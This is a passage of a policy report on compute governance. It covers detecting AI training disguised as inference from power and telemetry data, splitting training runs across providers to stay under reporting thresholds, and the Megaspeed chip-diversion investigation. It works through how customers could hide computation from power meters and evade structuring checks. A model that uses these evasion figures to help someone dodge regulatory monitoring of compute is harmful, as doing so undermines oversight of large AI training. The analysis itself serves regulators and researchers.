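Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces under four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the runs under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the remaining one, which mixed a lot of inference with training that changed only a small part of the model. Detection rose to 98% or more when they added a rule specifically for detecting the dip in power during an update.

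Gargiulo and Kulp found that these disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run that would normally take 90 days would take about 125 to 290 days. A company racing its competitors might not accept that delay, although a government-backed project might. The extra chip-hours would also appear in the provider's billing records.

#### Finding training from a building's power supply

Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter on the power supply of a whole data centre could detect training. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they used simulated power data. Their method looks for the cycle in power use that training repeats roughly once a second. This cycle is hard to follow because one slow chip delays the others and changes the rhythm. To track it, they borrowed a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Software divides five minutes of readings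 into short overlapping frames, measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency, and finds the slowly changing frequency that stands out most across the frames. The software reports training if this frequency stands out more than the one it finds in 99% of inference traces.

This method caught at least 96% of training runs in five minutes when the operator hid nothing. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was constant but only 23% after moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary utility meters are far too slow. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a study of how to find undeclared AI chips from electricity use, Parshall (2026) notes that commercial smart meters in the United States record every 15 minutes or every hour. The provider's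 existing billing data would not be enough, at least for this method.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the cycle. Only large, irregular changes in the amount of work per step had any success. The best version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, though, the software still detected 87% of such runs while wrongly flagging about one inference facility in a thousand. Varying the work this way did not slow the chips, but it made learning less efficient, so a small language model needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. Nobody has measured how much more a large model would need.

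A battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the power cycle without slowing the training, and some operators may install one anyway to protect the grid. In a cloud data centre, the provider could do this, but a tenant usually could not. Sharing the building would help a tenant more. The method still found the dominant training run when it accounted for only a fifth of the computing power, but a meter at the entrance would not show whose run it was. The method can also mistake inference that runs in regular batches for training, because it detects a rhythm in power use rather than a change in the model's weights.

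#### Reinforcement learning

Some ordinary training already resembles training disguised as inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem, and a program scores them. A training step then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the run. It can also run on separate groups of chips that do not need to exchange results after every step.

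Telemetry from a reinforcement learning run might show long periods of inference interrupted by short updates. The disguise that was hardest to detect in both studies (Rahman and Tajdari; Gargiulo and Kulp) followed a similar pattern. Neither study tested reinforcement learning, and the power-meter study covers only training in which all the chips advance together in regular steps. A provider could miss a reinforcement learning run, or mistake an honest one for an attempt at concealment. Declarations would help with honest customers, because the provider could compare a declared job with known examples of the same method.

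### Estimating the size of a job

Suppose a provider rents 30,000 H100s to one customer for 90 days and cannot read the chips' own counters. Its billing records show 64.8 million chip-hours. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, the most the cluster could have done is:

30,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

If the provider assumes utilisation between 25% and 50%, it would estimate 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take about a third. That range includes the 10^26 threshold, which the customer would cross at 43% utilisation, or at half that if the job used 8-bit numbers.

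| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 34% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 100% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |

The same arithmetic shows which customers a provider could clear or flag from their bills alone. Over 90 days, fewer than 13,000 H100s cannot reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic even at full speed, while more than 52,000 will pass it at only 25% utilisation. Between those numbers, the provider cannot tell from the bill whether the customer passed 10^26 operations. The provider would also need telemetry to find out how many chips took part in each job, and if a customer spread one job over several providers, even the total on one provider's bill would be misleading.

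A power reading narrows the estimate a little. Parshall calculates that a working H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, so this cluster should use about 30 megawatts before cooling. A much lower reading would mean that many of the chips had been idle. But the energy needed for one operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, depending mainly on the number format. Within 16-bit arithmetic, the energy still varied twofold, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some values take more energy to multiply than others. That range is as wide as the provider's initial estimate of 25% to 50% utilisation. Ordinary jobs probably vary less, since the researchers deliberately included extreme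 values. The provider could also calibrate its estimate on known jobs.

A dishonest customer can exploit the variation. The same study works out how much extra computation someone could hide from a perfect power meter, using a simple relation:

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

Take a customer who declares a 16-bit job that fills 42% of a chip's capacity. The meter's owner has to accept anything up to 2.19 picojoules per operation as honest. If the customer arranges the job so that each operation takes only 1.10, it saves 1.09 picojoules each time and can spend them on undeclared 8-bit operations that cost as little as 0.51. Each declared operation then provides cover for about 2.1 hidden ones. For the whole job, that comes to 0.90 of the chip's 16-bit capacity, and uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 0.26. The hidden work also has to fit into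 the remaining 58% of the time, and at 8-bit speed it just does:

0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 ≈ 0.58 × 2 ≈ 1.16

The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity for 16-bit arithmetic. This is a worst case in which every uncertainty favours the customer at once. A schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 41%. The limit falls to about 6% with much more information, including energy measurements from rerunning the declared job. A cloud provider normally cannot rerun the job because it lacks the customer's code and data.

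Heim and colleagues were right that providers can quantify a customer's computing use. Billing data gives an upper bound on that use, which is enough to decide which customers deserve attention. But the bound is too imprecise to prove that a customer near a legal threshold has crossed it, unless the provider can also read trustworthy counters on the chips.

### Purpose and small-scale misuse

Even with a perfect classification and an exact count, the provider would not know what a model was for. A system that drafts advertisements and one that designs proteins can produce the same traffic and draw the same power. Order 14110 had a separate reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but Heim and colleagues accept that a provider could not yet identify such models without looking at the customer's data.

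One argument for using the quantity of compute as a rough guide is that new capabilities, and their risks, are likely to appear first in models trained with the most compute. For inference, the amount of compute indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. This is a reason to watch the largest users, but it helps little against people who misuse a model someone else trained.

AI-assisted hacking is an example. In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on defence against hackers, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks that use AI agents. The agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers combined software written for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open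 models, whose weights anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that the weaknesses they exploited were not new, but that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

None of this requires a training run. Rahman and Tajdari ran inference with large open models, including China's DeepSeek-V3, on servers with no more than eight GPUs. Eight H100s running at full 16-bit speed for a month can perform about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. A classifier would correctly label the job as inference, but the power draw would not show whether the job was an attack on a hospital or a customer service chatbot.

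The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal included identity checks that applied however much compute a customer used, so they were better suited to this problem. They would have been less useful against a hacker who bought access to a model from an illegal reseller, because the cloud provider's customer is then the company that runs the model, and that company might be the only one with a record of the requests.

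## Splitting a training run across accounts and providers

Each provider's records cover only the machines it rents out. A customer who wants to avoid a reporting threshold can therefore split a training run among several accounts or providers, so that no single account reaches it. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reporting.

### The banking model and its arithmetic

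American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Persona (2025), a company that sells identity checks, explains that this duty applies whether a customer reaches the limit in one transaction or in several on the same day, so a bank has to add up each customer's transactions for the day. This covers the simplest way of splitting a deposit, but slower or more scattered deposits are harder to catch. FinTech Global's *Why structuring remains AML's hardest problem to spot* lists warning signs such as amounts just below the limit, the use of third parties, and activity that does not match the customer's income.

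Cloud providers could look for similar signs, such as a small company with no known investors renting thousands of accelerators. But a training run lasts for months, so a provider would have to total a customer's use over a much longer period. The customer must also be able to combine the parts of the training run into one model for them to be worth anything, whereas a money launderer's cash keeps its value in separate accounts.

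A customer could split the training run in the earlier example (60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation) sequentially or in parallel. In a sequential split, the customer trains for a while under one account, copies the partly trained weights and continues under another. In a parallel split, several smaller clusters train at the same time and exchange results.

| Division | Machines in each part | Likely FLOP per part | Upper limit, 16-bit | Upper limit, 8-bit |
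|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 for 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^26 |
| Two sequential parts | 60,000 for 45 days | 7.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Five parallel parts | 12,000 for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Ten parallel parts | 6,000 for 90 days | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |

If a training run is split into two sequential halves, each half stays under the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a provider that relies on the upper limit its billing data implies would still flag them. Splitting the run into ten parallel parts keeps each part under the threshold however the provider counts operations.

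Heim and colleagues call just finding more than ten providers with enough capacity "a formidable challenge". If training runs keep growing and the threshold stays fixed, the customer will need proportionally more providers. The customer could instead open several accounts with one provider, but Egan and Heim expect providers to detect this with their ordinary fraud checks. They accept that shell companies would make detection harder.

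A training run spread over two sites could have escaped the single-data-centre test in Executive Order 14110 even if one company owned both, so a developer might not have needed to hide anything. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, contrasts this test with advances in distributed training. The November 2026 US rule on remote access has its own test for linked data centres.

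### Why distance used to be costly

In ordinary training, the chips have to combine their results and update the shared weights before every new step. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

A sequential split avoids the problem because the weights move only once per part. At 10 gigabits a second, copying a model of 671 billion weights in 16-bit numbers takes about 18 minutes. Including the other data the customer needs to resume training makes the copy take several times longer.

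A parallel split is much more demanding. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if someone trained a model of that size, China's DeepSeek-V3, in the ordinary way over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each site sends and receives one 32-bit number per weight at every update:

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ 60 × 10^6 bits a second ≈ 8 days

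The run needed about 235,000 updates, so it would take some 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on different data for a set number of steps, H. The M sites then compare their new weights with the shared starting point and average the differences:

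average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − site's weights after H steps)

They use this average to update the shared weights, then repeat the cycle. With H at 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and the model is only slightly worse. Later methods also compress each message by rounding the numbers to a few bits or sending only the largest changes. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports up to 3,000 times less communication than ordinary training.

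The main drawback is that the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the learning. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, a customer with ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much compute as a customer with a single cluster.

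Newer results are more favourable. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion weights across eight separate groups of machines, and the models did as well on standard tests as ones trained the ordinary way. Their system does not wait for slow or broken sites, so a customer could lose one provider and keep training. Test scores are fairly coarse, though, and could miss a modest loss of efficiency.

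Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that splitting a training run over many small sites with slow connections would be about three times as expensive as training in one place. The estimate comes from a simulation whose main settings rest on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman warns that the figures become much less certain for the largest runs.

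### The largest runs across separate sites

The largest published training run over the public internet produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants joined and left as they pleased, with up to 20 contributing at once. Each needed a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The finished model scored about as well on several tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text.

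Two other projects in 2026 tested different conditions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, using the kind of connection that already exists between data centres. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes how the company Macrocosmos split a larger model between sites, so that no participant needed to hold all of it. The company stopped after two days, so this was a test of the system, not a complete training run. The table measures text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

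| Run | Weights | Text | Sites | Connection per site | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 servers | Public internet | Chips spent 82% of the time training |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 at once | 500 megabits a second down, 110 up | Chips spent 94.5% of the time training |
| Google DeepMind test (2026) | 12 billion | Not stated | Four US regions | 2–5 gigabits a second | Over 20 times faster than ordinary methods across sites |
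| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | Five US data centres | Median 1,322 megabits a second down, 856 up | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place |

The percentages measure speed and leave out any learning lost through drift. Rahman puts the training compute for Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about one two-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold.

Large developers have trained much bigger models across sites that belong to one company. Google trained Gemini across several sites and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to *multicluster training*, an online collection of notes. Microsoft has built a private network of up to 400 terabits a second to connect its AI data centres. With links like these, developers do not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a network of 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of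 fibre that could update a giant model at every step, adding at most 5% to the training time and less than 1% to construction costs. Developers spread training across sites to get enough electricity. By November 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) described power and cooling as forcing the largest clusters to spread out.

Epoch AI expects that projects that train models over the internet will not catch up with the leading developers this decade, mainly because they cannot gather enough chips. This forecast is less reassuring about structuring, because a rich customer could rent 6,000 H100s from each of ten companies instead of relying on volunteers. Ten sites is within the range that researchers have tested, and the connection between sites is no longer the obstacle, but nobody has shown that the method works with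 clusters of that size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI chips, calls distributed training the strongest sceptical argument against such monitoring and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

### A proposal to detect split runs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, argues that providers could catch structuring with records they mostly already keep. Much of its evidence on what providers record comes from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist co-wrote. The method depends on five assumptions, most of which weaken if one provider is offshore or refuses to cooperate.

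| Assumption | Why they make it | If one provider does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten companies can host a frontier training run | The hardware is extremely expensive | More companies can host one part of a split run, including some abroad |
| Providers record each job's operations, bandwidth between servers, memory use and internet traffic | They need most of this for billing and maintenance | The records may exist, but investigators cannot see them |
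| Providers know who their customers are | They already collect names and payment details, and could add KYC checks | The customer may use a name that matches nothing elsewhere |
| Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body | A law or voluntary agreement could require it | This fails for every job at that provider |
| The developer wants its model within about 18 months | Competitors would otherwise overtake it | This still holds |

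The method has two stages. The first checks whether a single job exceeds a set level for total operations, operations per second or network speed between servers. A job that exceeds all three levels counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a first-stage level of 10^24, so that this stage also detects the parts of a split run.

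The second stage adds up all of a customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines consecutive jobs, and also combines simultaneous jobs if they exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed exceeds a limit, an inspector looks at the customer.

The ten-part run in the example would fail both stages. Each part uses about 16 times the first-stage level of 10^24, and together the parts exceed the legal threshold. The customer would need to split the run into about 160 parts to bring each one below the first-stage level.

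The speed limit is even stricter. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train. For 10^26 operations over three years, the limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, which is the peak 16-bit speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. It would flag a cluster of 6,000 H100s without records from anyone else, but it would also flag every honest customer with a cluster that size. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because only a few companies can afford frontier training. But many more can afford a thousand H100s, and the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 15,000 clusters of that size.

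#### How well the method would work

Seferis and Fist did not run either procedure on real or simulated records. Their argument for them is most convincing for sequential splits, because the cluster runs at the same speed and the customer needs the same number of chip-hours, however many names it uses.

They also argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training requires. Rahman and Tajdari object that the whole defence fails if customers can pass training off as other work. Their objection is partly right. A customer cannot hide the size of its rental, so the first stage would still flag that customer. But the inspector then has to decide which of the many flagged customers are training, and a good disguise could mislead the inspector.

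The case for detecting parallel splits is weaker because it relies on the traffic between sites. Seferis and Fist would set the data limit a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary training. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each site would ordinarily send about 630 petabytes (million gigabytes) over the run, so a limit a thousand times lower would be 630 terabytes. The settings that Lidin and colleagues used for Covenant-72B, with one exchange every 30 steps and messages compressed by a factor of 146, would cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400, to about 144 terabytes per site. This is well under the limit and averages about 150 megabits a second over 90 days, which is not much for a data centre.

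The authorities could lower the limit, but they would then flag customers who are only moving large datasets. Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to form a regular pattern. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less confident, noting that the sites in the INTELLECT-1 run exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes and that a customer could vary the timing. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parts can train almost independently, as with models made of separate "experts" that a developer trains apart and joins at the end. Researchers have tried this only on a small scale.

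Traffic between a training run and the outside world is no longer suspicious in itself, because honest developers now train across several sites and OpenAI rents from several companies. Seferis and Fist treat any such traffic as suspicious on the premise that a normal run exchanges no data with the outside world. Reinforcement learning adds more legitimate traffic. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the start-up Prime Intellect, more than 800 machines produced attempts at tasks while others updated the model, according to Epoch AI. The first group did about four times as much computing as the second, and a provider hosting only the first group would have seen only inference.

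#### One provider outside the system

If nine of the ten providers in the example shared records, their combined total would be 1.4 × 10^26 operations, enough to reveal that the customer had crossed the threshold. If only six shared records, the total would be 9.4 × 10^25, just under the threshold. A sequential split needs only one uncooperative provider to stay under it, as long as that provider has a large enough cluster to do more than about a third of the work.

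Providers inside the system could still notice a customer exchanging data with an unknown site abroad, but they might not if the data passed through a third party. In the Covenant-72B run, participants exchanged updates through online storage run by Cloudflare. Each provider's log would have shown an ordinary connection to a storage service, so investigators would need Cloudflare's records too.

### Pooling records between providers

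To connect ten accounts, providers would first need a common way to identify customers. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes in place of legal names to protect privacy. The codes would work only if every provider gave a customer the same code, which requires a rule on what counts as one customer. If each registered company had its own code, providers could not use the codes to link ten shell companies with the same owner. They could if codes were assigned by beneficial owner, provided that the checks revealed the real owner.

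Somebody would also have to collect the reports and add them up. Egan and Heim proposed a way for providers to share information about customers who spread their purchases. Providers would have to start reporting far below the legal threshold, and Egan and Heim likewise recommended monitoring smaller users to catch structuring. If reports were required at 10^24 operations, a customer running a thousand H100s at full 16-bit speed would trigger one after 12 days. The reports would also need dates and traffic records, because a split run and several unrelated projects can add up to the same total.

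Providers have commercial reasons to object to sharing records with one another. They compete for the same large customers, and some compete with those customers in AI. Shared records would show each company what its rivals were selling and to whom, and competition law often restricts such exchanges. Sending the records to a public body instead would reduce this problem, especially if a law required it.

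Replacing customers' names with codes would protect privacy less than Seferis and Fist imply, because so few customers rent tens of thousands of accelerators that people in the industry could often guess who they were. Foreign spies would also value a single database that showed how much compute each developer used and where. Lu's reading of American case law suggests that the constitutional objection to collecting usage records would be weak, but companies or foreign governments might still oppose the collection.

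Seferis and Fist consider politics the main obstacle, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They hope that providers might share key information voluntarily before then. But providers that profit from customers who want to avoid checks would be the least likely to join a voluntary scheme, and their participation is the most needed.

It is also unclear whether structuring is worth the effort. Kryś and colleagues say they do not know how likely anyone is to try it. If crossing a threshold only means filing a report, few developers would pay for extra compute to avoid it. Rahman considers the added cost unattractive now but thinks developers might accept it if regulation began to hold them back. The incentive to structure would therefore be much stronger under a rule that denied compute to customers who failed a check.

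Rahman favours other measures, including a register of chips that can prove their location, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Rahman rejects limiting internet speed as far too burdensome and monitoring internet traffic as too easy to evade. A register would help less against customers who rent chips, because those chips may already be on it. Whistleblowers and financial investigators look more useful, because splitting a run across many sites takes more staff than running one cluster, and payments may link accounts that the providers' technical records do not.

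## Megaspeed: chips bought through a Singapore cloud company

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment. US authorities are investigating whether it broke export controls, in particular whether restricted chips reached China. They had announced no charges by late November 2026, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Much of the public evidence about the company comes from financial records.

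### A young company with a very large order

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to the filings summarised in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). TBPN Digest's *Singaporean firm Mega Speed scrutinized by US officials* (2025) reports that it split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed, and the filings list the same two Singaporeans as the only officers of both. One of them owns a further company, whose address Cheong and Lim (2025) traced in *The Megaspeed Mystery* to a co-working space where the receptionist had no record of it.

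Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023 and $294 million in 2024, while its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion. Financing brought in only $10 million in 2023, so the money for the equipment must have come later, from lenders or from customers who paid in advance.

Bloomberg estimated from Malaysian and Indonesian trade records that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reports of more than $4.8 billion. The American and Singaporean governments gave no figure in their statements on the case.

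The servers under investigation passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, SpeedMatrix, rents space in data centres in Malaysia and installs its own servers and chips there. SpeedMatrix is therefore a colocation tenant, and the data centres' operators can see little of what its machines do.

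One of Megaspeed's customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Corporate documents that Bloomberg found and Radar Digital summarises show that Apex signed a services agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, and indicate a prepayment of up to about $474 million that June. The agreement does not state its purpose, but a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that it was for renting AI computing power. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, put Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies in South-East Asia at about $4.2 billion, with assets as collateral. At the time, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad lawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this gap in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

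### Three governments investigate

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), which gives the official timeline, does not describe that activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents, working with Singaporean officials, checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

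Singapore's police and customs had started their own investigation in February 2025, into suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed on June 24, the day of the check. The two governments had therefore been investigating the same company separately for about four months.

The Singaporean police wanted to know whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia to another country, contrary to the buyers' declarations. They could not establish this from Singapore's own records. Home affairs minister K Shanmugam had described the same difficulty in a different server case in March 2025, when he told reporters that "we have no visibility beyond our borders" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). The police therefore asked the United States and the destination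 countries for information, particularly about Supermicro, an American server supplier. The ministry complains that Supermicro cooperated little and that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave limited help despite repeated requests.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence in connection with the declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they issued her a warning and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

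Identity checks that rely on lists of directors could have missed her. Her term as managing director ended in late 2023, according to press reports, yet both governments describe her as chief executive in June 2025. The Singaporean ministry also calls her one of the company's key controllers.

Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether SpeedMatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import AI chips, and it began requiring one to export powerful American chips only in July 2025. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed the month before. If SpeedMatrix sent chips abroad before July 2025, investigators would have no export permits to examine, only customs declarations that might be false.

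The case drew wide attention in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang. Accounts of the handover from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department conflict. The *New York Times* reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry in 2025 after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, citing the consent of senior Commerce officials. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, Commerce officials replied that the senior officials had neither interfered nor told investigators to share information with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department.

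On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata, SpeedMatrix and Apex. Officials will normally refuse them licences for anything subject to US export rules. This cuts off new chips and parts but does not remove machines already installed. Radar Digital notes that the listing does not by itself ban renting out those machines.

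### Established, alleged and denied

Official statements establish that the servers under investigation went through Singapore to Malaysia, that Nvidia stopped its sales, and that all three governments are still investigating. The evidence for the link to Alibaba is weaker. It comes from corporate documents and unnamed sources, though the documents give specific dates and sums.

The claim that Megaspeed's chips physically reached China remains an allegation. No government has published a number of missing chips, a route or a destination. The Entity List notice cites only a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). In a separate case, U.S. prosecutors have charged three people over an alleged scheme to send servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert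 Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Singapore has charged four people and four companies, including three firms in the Aperia group, in other cases, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026).

Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025, that it takes export controls seriously, and that it has cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

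### Who holds which record

The table lists the companies in the Megaspeed case, in order from the chip's maker to its final user, and the records that a business in each position would normally keep.

| Link | In this case | Records | Where its view ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Serial numbers, direct sales, some indirect sales | Delivery to a server maker or first buyer |
| Server supplier | Supermicro's records are among those Singapore wants | Which chips are in which server, invoices, delivery addresses | Delivery |
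| Buyer | Megaspeed | Orders, payments, transfers to subsidiaries, customer contracts | Its direct customers |
| Customs | Singapore and Malaysia | Import and export declarations | Its own border, and what the shipper declared |
| Operator | SpeedMatrix | Inventory, repairs, usage and access logs | The accounts of its direct customers |
| Landlord | Owners of the Malaysian data centres | Lease, visitors, deliveries, electricity | The outside of the tenant's servers |
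| Customer | Apex, part of Alibaba | Contract, payments, its own users' accounts | Anyone to whom it sublets |
| Final user | Not publicly confirmed | Code, data and finished models | None |

Nobody on this list sees the whole chain, and the companies nearest the final user are the hardest for American investigators to reach. Nvidia could hand over its sales records when Commerce asked, but those records would not show who logged in to a server in Malaysia.

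Layers of ownership make the gaps harder to bridge. Apex's immediate parent is a holding company in the Cayman Islands, with Alibaba above it in the ownership chain. A supplier that checked only where Megaspeed was registered would have seen a Singaporean buyer, and Megaspeed would have seen a Singaporean customer if it had checked only where Apex was registered. Megaspeed may well have known that Apex belonged to Alibaba. Companies further up the supply chain would have more difficulty finding out, because they have no contract with Apex and no right to ask who owns it.

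Subletting hides users even when every operator keeps accurate records. Suppose an operator rents 1,000 servers, each with eight GPUs, to one customer. The customer sublets 200 of the servers to a second company, which lets a laboratory use 50. The operator correctly bills one customer for 8,000 GPUs, but its records don't show that the laboratory is using 400 of them. A contract can forbid subletting or require the customer to name the other users, but the operator then depends on the customer's honesty.

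Bare-metal rental makes this harder to notice, because the customer can create logins for other people without involving the operator. If everyone connects through the customer's gateway in Singapore, the operator's access log records a Singaporean IP address but not the users' locations. The traffic and hours of use would be the same whoever was using the machines.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have covered Megaspeed, because the company bought its own hardware instead of reselling an American company's cloud service. Export controls on chips mainly restricted where the hardware went.

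### Chips that move and chips that stay

A case like this could involve physical diversion or hidden remote use. In physical diversion, someone ships the chips out of the declared data centre. In hidden remote use, the chips stay there, but a customer whom the operator has not disclosed, or does not know about, uses them over a network. The Entity List notice's phrase "unauthorized end uses or end users" could refer to either.

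A data centre with every chip in place may still be serving a forbidden customer, and confirming that all its customers are lawful does not show whether any chips are missing.

| Check | Chips moved elsewhere | Undisclosed remote customer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Catches it if inspectors see every site where the chips should be | Misses it unless they also examine contracts or question staff |
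| Serial-number count | Catches it, down to single chips if complete | Misses it |
| Location software | Catches it soon after the move, if nobody can falsify the reading | Misses it, because the chip is in the right place |
| Usage log | Gives a hint when machines stop reporting | Shows the account and its connections, but names the final user only if every reseller also keeps records |

#### What a visit can establish

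An inspection proves only what the inspectors saw that day, which limits what the June 2025 check can show. Singapore calls it a voluntary "post-shipment verification" at Megaspeed, with Alice Huang present. It presumably took place in Singapore, since Singaporean officials took part, but the servers had gone to Malaysia. Neither government has said how many chips the agents saw, if any. The agents could still have learned a good deal from documents and the interview.

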